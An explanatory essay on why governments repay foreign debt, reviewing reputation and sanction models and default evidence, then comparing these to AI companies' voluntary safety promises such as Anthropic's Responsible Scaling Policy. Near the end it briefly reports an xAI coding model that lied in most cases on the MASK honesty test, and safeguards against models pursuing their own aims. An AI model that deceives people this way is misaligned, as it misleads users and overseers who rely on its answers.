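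An unstable government will pay at most 40 for the chance to borrow and default next year, because that chance is worth 40 today. A stable government that intends to repay expects 40 every year from next year on, which is worth 160 today. Only the stable government will therefore pay a settlement just above 40. The settlement must also leave it willing to repay afterwards, and it does, because repaying forever is worth 200, while defaulting and settling in alternate years is worth about 189.

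A settlement can be too small to restore lending. If the unstable government valued next year at only 0.2, a payment of just over 20 would be more than it was willing to make. But with a settlement that small, a stable government would do best by defaulting and settling over and over, which is worth about 233. Lenders could infer from the payment that the government was stable, but not that it would repay, so they would not lend. In that case, Cole and colleagues consider a fixed period of exclusion the more plausible outcome.

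The size of the settlement depends on what an unstable government would refuse to pay, not on how much interest has accrued. This helps explain why some settlements were very generous. Honduras defaulted in the 1870s and by 1926 owed more than £30 million including interest. It settled for £1.2 million, payable over thirty years, and obtained a new loan in 1928.

In the history that Cole and colleagues collected, countries in default mostly settled before they received new loans. Peru defaulted in 1826, settled in 1849 and borrowed again in 1853. Mexico defaulted in 1827, reached a lasting agreement in 1886 and borrowed again two years later. But this order is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also appear if old bondholders could block new loans until they were paid.

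The American states are a better test. Nine of them defaulted in the early 1840s, and British lenders could do little about it. Britain could not cut off trade with one state because goods could travel through another, and its foreign secretary said that people who bought foreign securities did so at their own risk. Seven of the nine states eventually settled anyway, which direct sanctions alone cannot explain. The London *Times* predicted in 1846 that the states would see the merit of "purchasing a restoration of their forfeited respectability". By 1849, Pennsylvania's bonds sold in London at 80, up from 33 a decade earlier.

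Other cases fit less well. Costa Rica settled in 1885 and paid for ten years without receiving a new loan. It borrowed again only in 1911, after giving the bankers' representative the right to collect its customs duties if it defaulted, which is closer to a direct sanction than to a signal. Minnesota settled at fifty cents on the dollar in 1881 and borrowed again within a year, but it settled only after its supreme court had struck down a ban on paying, so the settlement is little evidence of how willing its people were to pay. Most Latin American countries that defaulted in the 1930s settled in the 1940s and 1950s, but private lending did not clearly revive.

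This model barely challenges the theorem, because both kinds of government repay only when they benefit from it, and either would default if it could then buy insurance abroad. Cole and colleagues acknowledge in a note that they assume such contracts are unavailable. Their model can explain how a country returns to the loan market, but not why that market exists when a defaulter can save.

### Thirty-one years to regain full trust

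*Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) departs from the theorem by assuming that some governments cannot default. As in Barro's model, a government is either this committed type or an opportunistic one, but here either type can replace the other at any time without lenders noticing. Because the type can change, lenders can come to trust a government again after it defaults.

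The working-paper version, *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018), contains a numerical example. Each year, an opportunistic government has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a committed one, and a committed government has a 2 percent chance of being replaced by an opportunistic one. Output is constant, and foreign lenders want an average return of 1 percent. The country's bonds pay back about a fifth of the remaining principal each year. A default cancels the whole debt and proves that the government is opportunistic, but it carries no other penalty, and the country can sell new bonds the same day.

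An opportunistic government borrows exactly as a committed one would, because borrowing in any other way would reveal that it is opportunistic, so its only decision is when to default. For the same reason as in Barro's model, it follows a mixed strategy, defaulting at random with a probability that changes over time.

Solving the equations for this example gives the path of a country that has not defaulted again:

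| Years since default | Belief that the government is committed (percent) | Bond price (safe bond = 1) | Interest rate (percent) | Default rate as lenders see it (percent a year) | Default rate of an opportunistic government (percent a year) | Debt (percent of output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 14.5 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 17 | 0.64 | 13.1 | 13 | 16 | 10 |
| 20 | 57 | 0.73 | 8.9 | 10 | 23 | 38 |
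| 30 | 97 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 4 | 159 | 75 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 2 | defaults at once | 99 |

An opportunistic government's default rate rises over time, while the overall default rate that lenders face falls. At a rate of 159 percent a year, an opportunist would default after seven or eight months on average. But the longer a country goes without defaulting, the less likely it is that an opportunist is in power. This outweighs the rise in the opportunist's default rate, so lenders pay more for the bonds.

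After about 31 years without default, lenders are certain that the government is committed. Amador and Phelan call this point the graduation date. From then on, lenders learn nothing from another year without default, so the bond price stays constant. It remains below the price of a safe bond because a committed government can still lose power to an opportunistic one, which defaults immediately. As a result, even a country that has graduated defaults once every fifty years on average.

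Few countries graduate at their first attempt. By the model's formula, only about 4 percent get through the 31 years without another default, and the average time from a default to graduation is a little under 200 years. (The working paper puts the first figure at a little under 10 percent, which is inconsistent with its own 200-year average.)

The model reproduces several facts that are hard to explain with older theories. Countries that have defaulted recently tend to default again, and they pay high interest even when they owe little, a pattern economists call debt intolerance. In the model, the countries with the most debt pay the lowest rates because their debt and their trustworthiness have grown together since their last default. Amador and Phelan suggest that Mexico, which has not defaulted since the 1980s, may have graduated from debt intolerance.

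### Who pays the lenders back?

A default always returns the government to the same position, with no debt and no trust. An opportunistic government that is willing to default after five, fifteen or twenty-five years must therefore be equally well off at each date, and no better off than on the day after a default. This is possible only if its consumption never changes. In the example, it consumes 100.3 when output is 100, so it always receives 0.3 more from lenders than it pays them.

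That steady inflow explains why bond prices rise with debt. Twenty years after a default, the country owes its bondholders 8.0 a year and raises 8.3 by selling new bonds, a net inflow of 0.3. The payments grow with the debt, so the country can keep receiving 0.3 only if its new bonds sell for more, which requires lenders to see less risk of default. The path of prices therefore determines how often lenders must expect defaults, and that determines how fast their belief rises.

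The price stops rising at the graduation date. As the debt keeps growing, the inflow shrinks and then becomes an outflow. An opportunistic government defaults as soon as it can no longer get its inflow of 0.3, before it would have to make net payments to lenders. It makes many payments to bondholders over the years, but always out of larger sums it has just borrowed, so it never repays on net.

Lenders still break even on average, so committed governments must be covering some of what opportunistic governments don't repay. In the example, if a committed government stays in power after graduation, its country's consumption falls over the next thirty years to about 97 percent of output. The other 3 percent goes to bondholders, partly to repay money that earlier opportunistic governments borrowed and spent. Opportunists can borrow only because a committed government may later take over the debt.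 In a simpler version of the model, which Amador and Phelan solve exactly, the amount that opportunists can extract approaches zero as the chance of a committed successor approaches zero.

An opportunistic government is never better off than on the day after a default, so a good reputation has no value to it on the equilibrium path. Thirty years after a default, lenders are 97 percent sure that the government is committed, and it borrows at 3.5 percent. But it owes 75 percent of a year's output, and this debt exactly cancels the benefit of the better terms. In Barro's model, by contrast, an opportunist with a clean record is better off than one that has been found out.

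Reputation does become valuable if something unexpected happens. After a permanent rise in output, the country's reputation is better than its debt requires, and an opportunist stops defaulting for a while to benefit from it. After a fall, its reputation is too low for its debt, and it may default immediately. Suppose a country last defaulted twenty years ago, belief stands at 57 percent, and its debt now requires 70 percent. By Bayes' rule, belief in the countries that don't default rises to 70 percent only if about 19 percent of such countries default at once. Lenders cannot tell in advance which ones will default. This would explain why bad economic news predicts defaults only weakly.

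This model fits Bulow and Rogoff's theorem better than one might expect. The theorem covers every borrower that prefers more to less, and the opportunistic governments here behave as it suggests they would, never giving up any of their own output to repay. Lending exists because there are other governments, not covered by the theorem, that have no choice but to repay. Reputation determines how much lenders will advance, and at what price, while they are unsure which kind of government is in power, but fear of a bad reputation does not make any government repay on balance.

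The model also assumes that a committed government follows a particular borrowing rule, and that lenders treat any departure from it as proof that the government is opportunistic. Amador and Phelan show that a wide range of rules leads to the same pattern, and that a committed government will follow the rule if it is impatient enough. But under this assumption, a government cannot earn trust by borrowing less than lenders expect. In a model by Fourakis (2022), governments do borrow less to look trustworthy. Transparency initiatives or fiscal rules that weaken this motive lead them to borrow too much, a loss to citizens of between 0.23 and 0.85 percent of their consumption every year.

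### Why would a larger haircut cost more trust?

Most real defaults are partial. After a restructuring, governments that imposed a larger haircut have tended to pay higher interest on new bonds. This is puzzling, because a larger haircut leaves a country with less debt and should make it a safer borrower.

In *Reputation and Partial Default*, Amador and Phelan (2021) add to their model events that lenders cannot see, which sometimes force even a committed government to impose a haircut, though never to cancel its whole debt. An opportunistic government can choose a haircut of any size at any time. A partial default therefore no longer proves which type is in power.

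Suppose opportunists never chose a haircut of 25 percent. Lenders would then know that any government imposing one was committed, so an opportunist could cancel a quarter of its debt and also improve its reputation. This temptation disappears only if opportunists choose each available haircut some of the time, which they will do only if all the haircuts are equally attractive. A larger haircut cancels more debt, so it must also damage the government's reputation more.

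In equilibrium, a haircut returns the country to the point on its path where its remaining debt would be normal. The table above gives a rough idea of the effect. A country that has gone thirty years without a default owes 75 percent of output and pays 3.5 percent interest. A haircut of a quarter reduces its debt to 56 percent of output and raises its interest rate to about 6 percent. A haircut of three quarters reduces its debt to 19 percent, the level it would owe fourteen years after a complete default, and raises its rate to about 12 percent.

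The ranking does not depend on how often events force a committed government to default, or on how patient opportunists are. But it holds only for debts up to the level a country reaches at its graduation date, since opportunists never let their debts grow beyond that. Amador and Phelan check on a computer that their example is an equilibrium, but they do not prove that one always exists. They also believe, but do not prove, that no other equilibrium with borrowing is possible.

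## What does the record of defaults show about why states repay?

If governments repay to protect their reputation, those that default should lose their lenders' trust, pay more interest afterwards and regain that trust only slowly. The penalty should be heavier when lenders did not expect the default or lost more from it. If governments repay because they fear direct sanctions, defaulters should face lawsuits, asset seizures or lost trade, and governments that creditors cannot sanction should seldom repay.

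Both accounts predict that defaulters will find it harder to borrow. Lenders may distrust a country that has defaulted, or they may fear that an earlier creditor could seize the money they lend it. A fall in lending after a default therefore does not show which account is right. Better evidence comes from times and places where lenders could impose few sanctions, and from cases where the same government treated some creditors better than others.

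### Do lenders remember a default?

When Bulow and Rogoff wrote that forgiven debts would be forgotten, the historical evidence supported them. They cited Lindert and Morton's *How Sovereign Debt Has Worked* (1989), which concluded that investors took little notice of a government's past repayment record. They also cited Eichengreen's *Til Debt Do Us Part* (1987), a study of American lending between 1920 and 1955. It found little sign that countries that defaulted in the 1930s had more trouble borrowing after the war than those that kept paying.

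Estimates for the decades before 1914 show that the interest-rate penalty for default faded quickly. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) cites Flandreau and Zumer, who found that a default added about 5 percentage points to a country's interest rate. The penalty fell to 0.9 points one year after a settlement and 0.45 points after ten years. Flandreau and Zumer concluded that, over the medium run, a defaulter lost less through higher interest than it saved by not repaying.

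For *Reputation and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Tomz (2007) used archives in nine countries to follow sovereign borrowers across three centuries. Tomz argued that investors do learn from a government's conduct, but that its standing changes mainly when it acts contrary to their expectations. In this account, investors are wary of first-time borrowers and offer better terms as a record of payment builds up. Lenders learn little from a default by a country they already distrusted, so an average over all defaulters could hide a large loss of trust in the few that surprised their lenders.

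Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that the older studies had a different flaw, which was that they recorded whether a country had defaulted but not how much its creditors lost. They estimated the haircut, the percentage creditors lost, in 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Their preferred measure compares the present value of the new debt with that of the old, so a delay alone can produce a haircut. At 10 percent interest, a payment of 100 due in one year is worth 91 today. If the government postpones the payment to the tenth year without adding interest, it is worth 39 today, and the creditor has lost 58 percent. The average haircut in the data was 37 percent, and the largest were above 90 percent.

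Cruces and Trebesch then examined the interest rates on government bonds in 47 countries from 1993 to 2010. Using only a yes-or-no measure of default, they reproduced the older finding. Defaulters paid 2.6 percentage points more in the first year after a restructuring and 1.5 points more in the second, with no clear difference after that. When they used the size of the haircut instead, the penalty lasted longer. A haircut of 40 percent went with 2.7 points of extra interest in the first year and still 1.3 points in the fourth and fifth.

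Countries that imposed larger haircuts also took longer to borrow again. On average, countries that imposed a haircut below 30 percent returned to the market 2.3 years after the restructuring, and the others after 6.1 years. More than half of the countries that imposed haircuts above 60 percent had still not returned ten years later.

Larger haircuts damage trust more, as Amador and Phelan's model predicts, but some of the details fit the reputation explanation less well. In the strictest version of the test, which controls for debt, credit ratings and political risk, a default with an average haircut added about 1.6 percentage points to the interest rate in the first year and nothing measurable afterwards. Larger haircuts still went with higher interest rates, but the gap was wider in the sixth and seventh years than in the fourth and fifth. If good conduct gradually restores trust, the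 gap should have narrowed. The interest rate results also rest on only 27 restructurings.

Even if all of this extra interest is a penalty for default, it seems too small to explain repayment. Suppose a government owes 100 and imposes a haircut of 40. If it refinanced the remaining 60 at once and paid the first-year premium of 2.7 points for seven years, the extra interest would be about 1.6 a year, or 11 in total. That is far less than the 40 it saved, so any deterrent must come mainly from something other than the interest rate.

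### Fewer lenders rather than none

States may repay because defaulting would limit how much they can borrow. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) uses confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign lenders provided to public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. Earlier researchers often relied on total flows of credit, which can make a country look shut out of borrowing when it is not. If a government borrows 50 from one bank and repays 80 to others, its total debt falls by 30, which hides the new loan.

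In data on individual loans, complete exclusion from credit after a default is rare and short. About two thirds of governments obtained some new private credit within a year of defaulting, usually before they had settled with their old creditors. The median wait was nine months, whereas earlier estimates ranged from three to seven years. Graf von Luckner and Horn show that, in the standard models descended from Eaton and Gersovitz, nine months without credit is too mild a punishment to support as much debt as countries actually owe.

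But default did reduce how much governments could borrow. New credit fell by 53 percent on average, and by about 90 percent in the fourth year. It took more than a decade to recover fully. More than half of a defaulter's private foreign creditors never lent to it again, and much of the new money came from lenders that specialise in countries in distress. Governments that had relied on selling bonds to the public often could not sell any for years.

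A country in crisis might also borrow less because it wants less credit, for example if its government has cancelled building projects. In that case, lenders competing for less business should have lowered their interest rates. Rates rose moderately instead, which suggests that the supply of credit shrank. This pattern fits reputation as a belief about the borrower's type better than it fits a trigger strategy, in which all lenders would withdraw at once for an agreed period. Instead, the cautious lenders leave and the more tolerant ones stay, and a government can rebuild its record by repaying them.

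### Would the defaulters have paid more anyway?

Governments that default differ from governments that repay in ways that would raise their borrowing costs even if they had repaid. Suppose the price of copper halves, and a country that exports it defaults and then pays 3 percentage points more interest. If lenders would have charged it 2 points more after the fall in price even without a default, the penalty for defaulting was only 1 point.

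Cruces and Trebesch reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent, such as a history of weak tax collection. They also control for growth, inflation, public debt and several other changing conditions. But investors may know of a weakness that these measures miss, and that weakness may lead a country both to impose a larger haircut and to pay more interest later. Cruces and Trebesch concede that they cannot tell whether they are observing punishment, a loss of reputation or neither.

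There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because governments that expect a heavy penalty are more likely to keep paying, and the data include penalties only for governments that defaulted. The measured costs may therefore understate what a default would cost the governments that kept paying.

A country's prospects can obscure the effect of its record. Suriname defaulted in 2020 and completed a restructuring in late 2023, in which bondholders gave up about a quarter of what it owed them and received new bonds and a claim on future oil revenue. In 2024 an oil company committed more than $10 billion to a field off Suriname's coast, and in the autumn of 2025 the country sold about $1.6 billion of new bonds. The oil investment would have made Suriname more attractive to lenders whatever its record, so its return to the markets after two years may not mean that they had forgiven a moderate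 haircut.

To separate the effect of a default from the conditions that cause it, researchers need something that makes default more likely without otherwise changing the economy. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Hébert and Schreger, 2017) uses a series of American court rulings about Argentina's debt. A ruling against Argentina made a new default more likely but contained no news about its harvests or exports. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of default reduced the value of Argentine companies' shares by about 6 percent.

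This is strong evidence that default is costly, but it does not show why. Some of the damage may have nothing to do with foreign lenders' trust or sanctions. For example, a country's banks often hold its government's bonds, so a default leaves them with less to lend to local firms.

### American states that nobody could force to pay

The clearest evidence that reputation motivates repayment comes from the American states that defaulted in the early 1840s, which Cole and colleagues also studied. Foreign creditors could not cut off a single state's trade, and the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution prevented them from suing in federal court. *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* (English, 1996) found that most of the states eventually repaid in full even without such sanctions, apparently to keep their access to loans.

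The record looks more mixed in *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*, which counts nine defaulting states. Four ultimately repudiated all or part of their debts, and three renegotiated them substantially. Pennsylvania and Maryland had no property tax when their debts began to grow, and they defaulted because they were slow to introduce one. Both resumed payment with back interest after a few years, once the tax brought in money.

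The southern states of Florida, Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas had issued bonds to set up banks that mainly served large cotton growers. Most voters had gained nothing from the banks and had never expected to pay for them. All of the states had a reputation to protect, so reputation cannot by itself explain why some paid and others repudiated their debts. The outcome seems to have depended on how easily each state could raise the money and whether its taxpayers thought the debt was theirs.

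Some of the defaulters were also able to borrow again soon and cheaply, according to *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints*. This counts against the view that states repay because they fear a long exclusion from credit. One possible explanation is that states rewrote their constitutions after the crisis to restrict borrowing, so lenders may have been relying on the new rules as much as on a restored reputation.

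### Gunboats and lost trade

Before 1914, lenders to independent countries could sometimes call on their own governments for help. Mitchener and Weidenmier list 43 defaults between 1870 and 1913. In 12 of them, foreign powers used or threatened force, or took control of the defaulter's finances. Mitchener and Weidenmier call these measures "supersanctions". In another six cases, private creditors took over assets such as railways or public land.

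Venezuela stopped paying its debts during a civil war that began in 1898. In December 1902, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports and seized customs houses, and two months later its president agreed to arbitration. Britain ran Egypt's public finances from the early 1880s. Over roughly a decade, Egypt's government debt fell from ten to five times annual tax revenue, and the country could borrow at about half its previous interest rate.

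To measure lenders' confidence, Mitchener and Weidenmier asked what yearly chance of losing everything would make a country's bonds only as attractive as safe British ones. If the country's bonds paid 8 percent and British bonds paid 3 percent, the chance p would satisfy

8(1 − p) − 100p = 3,

which gives 4.6 percent. If the country's rate then fell to 5 percent, the implied chance would be 1.9 percent. In the five countries that sold bonds both before and after a supersanction, this measure fell by 63 percent on average, although in Nicaragua it rose.

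Because British officials now controlled Egypt's money, investors did not have to believe that its government had become more honest. In that sense, foreign control worked as a commitment, though other countries had imposed it. It is harder to establish whether the threat of such control deterred other governments from defaulting.

Defaulters faced a 12 in 43 risk of intervention, but creditor powers usually intervened where they had strategic interests, and they often had grievances besides unpaid bonds. For example, Venezuela's civil war had destroyed foreign property, and Greece accepted financial control after losing a war and failing to pay the indemnity. If the great powers also tended to intervene in weak countries that paid their debts, paying offered less protection than the figure suggests. Tomz, drawing partly on data on military disputes, concluded that creditors had not used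 the threat of force to make governments repay. The two sides agree that the interventions took place but disagree about whether default was the reason for them.

Lost trade would be a milder sanction. *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts* (Rose, 2005) found that after a government renegotiated its debts, its trade with the creditor countries was about 8 percent a year lower, for about 15 years, than the size of the two economies and the distance between them would predict. But Martinez and Sandleris reanalysed the data and found that defaulters' trade with other countries also fell, and that their trade with creditors did not fall significantly more. That looks more like the effect of a troubled economy than deliberate punishment. Mitchener and Weidenmier point out that a fall in trade could still deter default, whatever causes it.

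Mitchener and Weidenmier examined almost 9,000 pairs of trading countries from 1870 to 1913 and found no general fall in trade after a default. Trade fell mainly where foreign powers had stepped in, by about 30 percent in Venezuela, 20 percent in Greece and more than 40 percent in Egypt. An earlier episode suggests that withholding trade credit was not much of a threat either. In the 1860s Barings, the largest provider of such credit, asked the British government to make Guatemala pay its debts. Barings would hardly have needed to ask if it could have forced payment by itself.

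Trade did give lenders leverage over the Confederacy, the southern side in the American Civil War. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (Weidenmier 2004) describes how it sold bonds in England, largely to settle overdue bills with gun makers who had stopped supplying it on credit. It kept paying bondholders until March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. A government so close to collapse had little use for a long-term reputation but urgently needed guns, so this case supports direct sanctions as the reason for repayment. However, the bonds covered less than 2 percent of its spending, and Weidenmier concludes that the threat of sanctions can support only a small amount of lending.

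### Creditors in court

Lawsuits have become the main direct sanction since the 1990s. Foreign governments were largely immune from suit until the United States and Britain changed their laws in the 1970s. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) uses court records to document 158 cases that banks, investment funds and other commercial creditors brought against 34 defaulting governments between 1976 and 2010. Creditors sued in about 5 percent of restructurings in the 1980s and in 30 to 50 percent after 2000. Many of the later plaintiffs were funds that buy defaulted debt cheaply and sue for the full amount.

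These funds rarely seize much, because most government property is still protected. Instead they threaten the payments a government makes or receives abroad. If a country sells a new bond in New York, an old creditor may try to intercept the proceeds or the later interest payments, so new investors stay away. Schumacher and colleagues counted how often governments in developing countries sold bonds abroad, treating each country in each year from 1980 to 2010 as one observation.

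| Situation | Observations | Share with a new foreign bond (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No current or recent default | 3,220 | 14.2 |
| Up to three years after a default, no lawsuit | 191 | 17.8 |
| Creditor lawsuit under way | 249 | 4.8 |
| Creditors trying to seize assets | 140 | 1.4 |
| Creditor lawsuit under way, 2000s only | 110 | 0 |

Comparing the second row with those below it suggests that a recent default did little to keep a country out of the bond market unless creditors were also suing. This is consistent with Graf von Luckner and Horn's finding that defaulters can usually still borrow somewhere, because much of that borrowing is bank loans, which do not depend on a public sale of bonds.

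Creditors do not sue governments at random, however. Argentina alone accounts for 50 of the 158 cases, and a government that treats its creditors harshly may both attract lawsuits and deter new lenders. Schumacher and colleagues allowed for the size of the haircut and the severity of the crisis, and found that companies in the same countries could still borrow abroad during the lawsuits, which makes a general economic collapse an unlikely explanation. Reputation remains a possible explanation, because investors who distrusted only the government would also have kept lending to companies.

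Individual cases show the courts' effect more directly. The hedge fund Elliott stayed out of Peru's 1997 restructuring, and in 2000 it blocked an interest payment to the creditors who had joined. Peru had to either pay Elliott or default on all of its restructured bonds, and it quickly paid about $58 million. Creditors with claims of less than $500 million disrupted the Republic of Congo's oil exports for years.

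Until mid-2017, Venezuela paid its bondholders in full and on time while it defaulted on most other creditors and its people lacked food and medicine. Press reports attributed this to fear that bondholders would seize its oil shipments and foreign assets. A government concerned with a general reputation for honesty would have had less reason to favour the creditors who could hurt it most. Venezuela may also have wanted to keep its access to the bond market in particular, although doing so was very expensive at the time.

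Lawsuits cannot explain why governments repaid before courts would hear such cases, and such suits were still rare in the 1980s. But Bulow and Rogoff's proof assumes that a defaulter can keep its savings safely abroad, and lawsuits weaken that assumption. A creditor who can intercept a bond payment in New York may also be able to reach a deposit there, so the growth of litigation makes default riskier even for a country that never wants to borrow again.

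### When both accounts fit

The two accounts can be hard to separate, as Argentina shows. It defaulted in 2001, and most of its creditors later accepted new bonds. Elliott and other funds refused, and persuaded an American court to forbid banks from passing on Argentina's payments to the other bondholders unless it also paid the funds. The government would not pay them, and in July 2014 it defaulted again. A new government took office in December 2015, settled with the funds for more than $10 billion, and in April 2016 sold $16.5 billion of bonds abroad.

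This sequence closely matches the theory of Cole and colleagues, in which a more stable government settles an old debt to show that it has replaced an untrustworthy one. A direct sanction would produce the same sequence, since the court lifted its ban once Argentina had paid. Investors had good reasons to return under both explanations, and the date of their return does not show whether Argentina's improved reputation or the end of the ban mattered more.

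Statistical comparisons across many countries have not resolved the question either. In *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt tested four explanations of default on data for developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015. Reputation and spillovers from other countries had the largest effects, while the evidence for punishment and domestic politics was less convincing. But a sanction that works as a threat leaves few traces in such data, because governments that fear it pay before anyone uses it. Peru's payment to Elliott, for example, would look like good conduct to anyone who did not know about the court order.

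## How far do these models carry over to AI companies' safety promises?

An AI company that promises to pause, test or restrict a model if certain dangers appear is in much the same position as a government that borrows abroad. Employees take jobs because of that promise, and lawmakers may decide that stricter rules can wait. Keeping the promise requires almost no sacrifice until the company has a model that meets the condition. By then the model is ready to sell, rivals are close behind, and the people who relied on the promise cannot undo their decisions. This problem, called time inconsistency, can arise without bad motives. The parallels below with inflation and debt are inferences from the economic models, not findings about AI companies, except where a named source draws the comparison.

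### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under these voluntary rules, if a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

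*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes how the exceptions to the promise widened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also revise the whole policy. The promise was never a commitment in the economists' sense, because the company could undo it when the time to act came.

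Anthropic passed the first costly test of its safety promises in May 2025, when it switched on its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous chemical and biological requests. The same month, according to its own version history (Anthropic, 2026), it narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

The next levels would have been far harder to meet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) gives the most detailed account of the problem. Holden Karnofsky had worked on the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally took the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its models from theft by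 state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pledge to pause. It turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

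The policy's main justification is competition. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also told *Time* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' help.

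Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced a very damaging pause, so people felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. In Oh and Garfinkel's model, a central bank has the same incentive to skew its forecast when a law ties its policy to that forecast.

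A pause might also have convinced nobody that the risk was high. Nine months after switching on its third level of safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of this, even though it had supported a randomised trial. Karnofsky expected that if one company paused without such evidence, outsiders would see it as a false alarm.

### A promise too expensive to keep

In Barro and Gordon's model, a government can credibly promise inflation of about half a percent, but not zero. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It kept the less demanding promise, withdrew the one that was too demanding to keep, and now describes its goals as "ambitious but achievable".

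The comparison supports version 3.0 only in part. Barro and Gordon's modest promise is believable because the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Karnofsky expects that missing a published goal would bring embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews, but he accepts that whether this will be as powerful as the threat of a pause is an open question.

A government's temptation to inflate is about the same size every year, but the value of releasing an AI model can rise steeply from one generation to the next. Suppose that trust is worth 10 a year to a company with a discount rate of 10 percent. Losing that trust for ever would be a loss of 100, so the company would resist any smaller temptation. Now suppose that each year there is a one in five chance of a model so valuable that the company would release it however much trust it lost. The trust it can expect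 to enjoy before then is worth only about 27. The prospect of one irresistible temptation therefore makes the company less able to resist much smaller ones today. If everyone knew which model would be the irresistible one, the argument about a known final year would apply, and no earlier promise would be credible either.

Reputation also works only if someone remains to withdraw trust after a promise is broken. It can deter a company from skipping a test or releasing a model that helps a few criminals, but it works less well when a breach could cause a catastrophe so large that next year's sales would no longer matter.

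### Can outsiders see a breach?

Governments publish inflation figures every month, but an AI company usually writes its own safety rule, runs the test and interprets the result. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies, describes three disputes that show how much this matters.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. Anyone could compare the two numbers, but xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

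The other two disputes are harder to judge from outside. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's policy this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The same month, Google released an upgrade that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for an earlier model. Google relied on the earlier model's published risk evaluations, and said that further tests, which it did not publish, had confirmed the upgrade was safe.

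No independent body settled these disputes before the models went on sale. A trigger strategy requires people to agree that a breach has happened, but here the company can usually interpret the rule so that none has. Sometimes the company itself does not know whether a breach has happened. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high.

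### Who would withdraw what?

Lenders who distrust a government can protect themselves by not lending to it, but refusing to buy an AI company's products does not protect people from a catastrophe caused by its models. Most of the people a safety promise protects have no dealings with the company that they could end.

The customers and investors who do have such dealings may gain from a breach, since it brings them a better model sooner. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns. In the debt models, by contrast, the lenders who would punish a default lose money from it.

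Skilled staff are the most plausible source of punishment, because a company cannot easily replace them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the firms they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those firms become much more interested in the practice. But this pressure depends on differences between employers. If every leading company drops its promise to pause, a disappointed researcher who wants to keep working on frontier AI has no better employer to move to.

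A company that loses some customers or investors can look for others, just as Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter could take its money to another bank. Anthropic seems to have had little trouble. Seven months after version 3.0, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing in preparation. But demand for its models may have hidden a loss of trust, much as Suriname's oil may have hidden the effects of its default.

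Governments could also respond to a breach. Williams and Freund think that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. As in Cole and Kehoe's model, the company would then be protecting a separate relationship that it cannot do without. The strength of this deterrent depends on how willing the government is to regulate.

### Does the company's type last?

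A company reveals little about itself by keeping a promise that requires little sacrifice. Until a model was due to trigger the pause, Anthropic would have honoured its pledge whether it was committed or opportunistic, so outsiders could not tell which it was from its years of compliance. In Barro's model, the public learns nothing in the early years of a term for the same reason.

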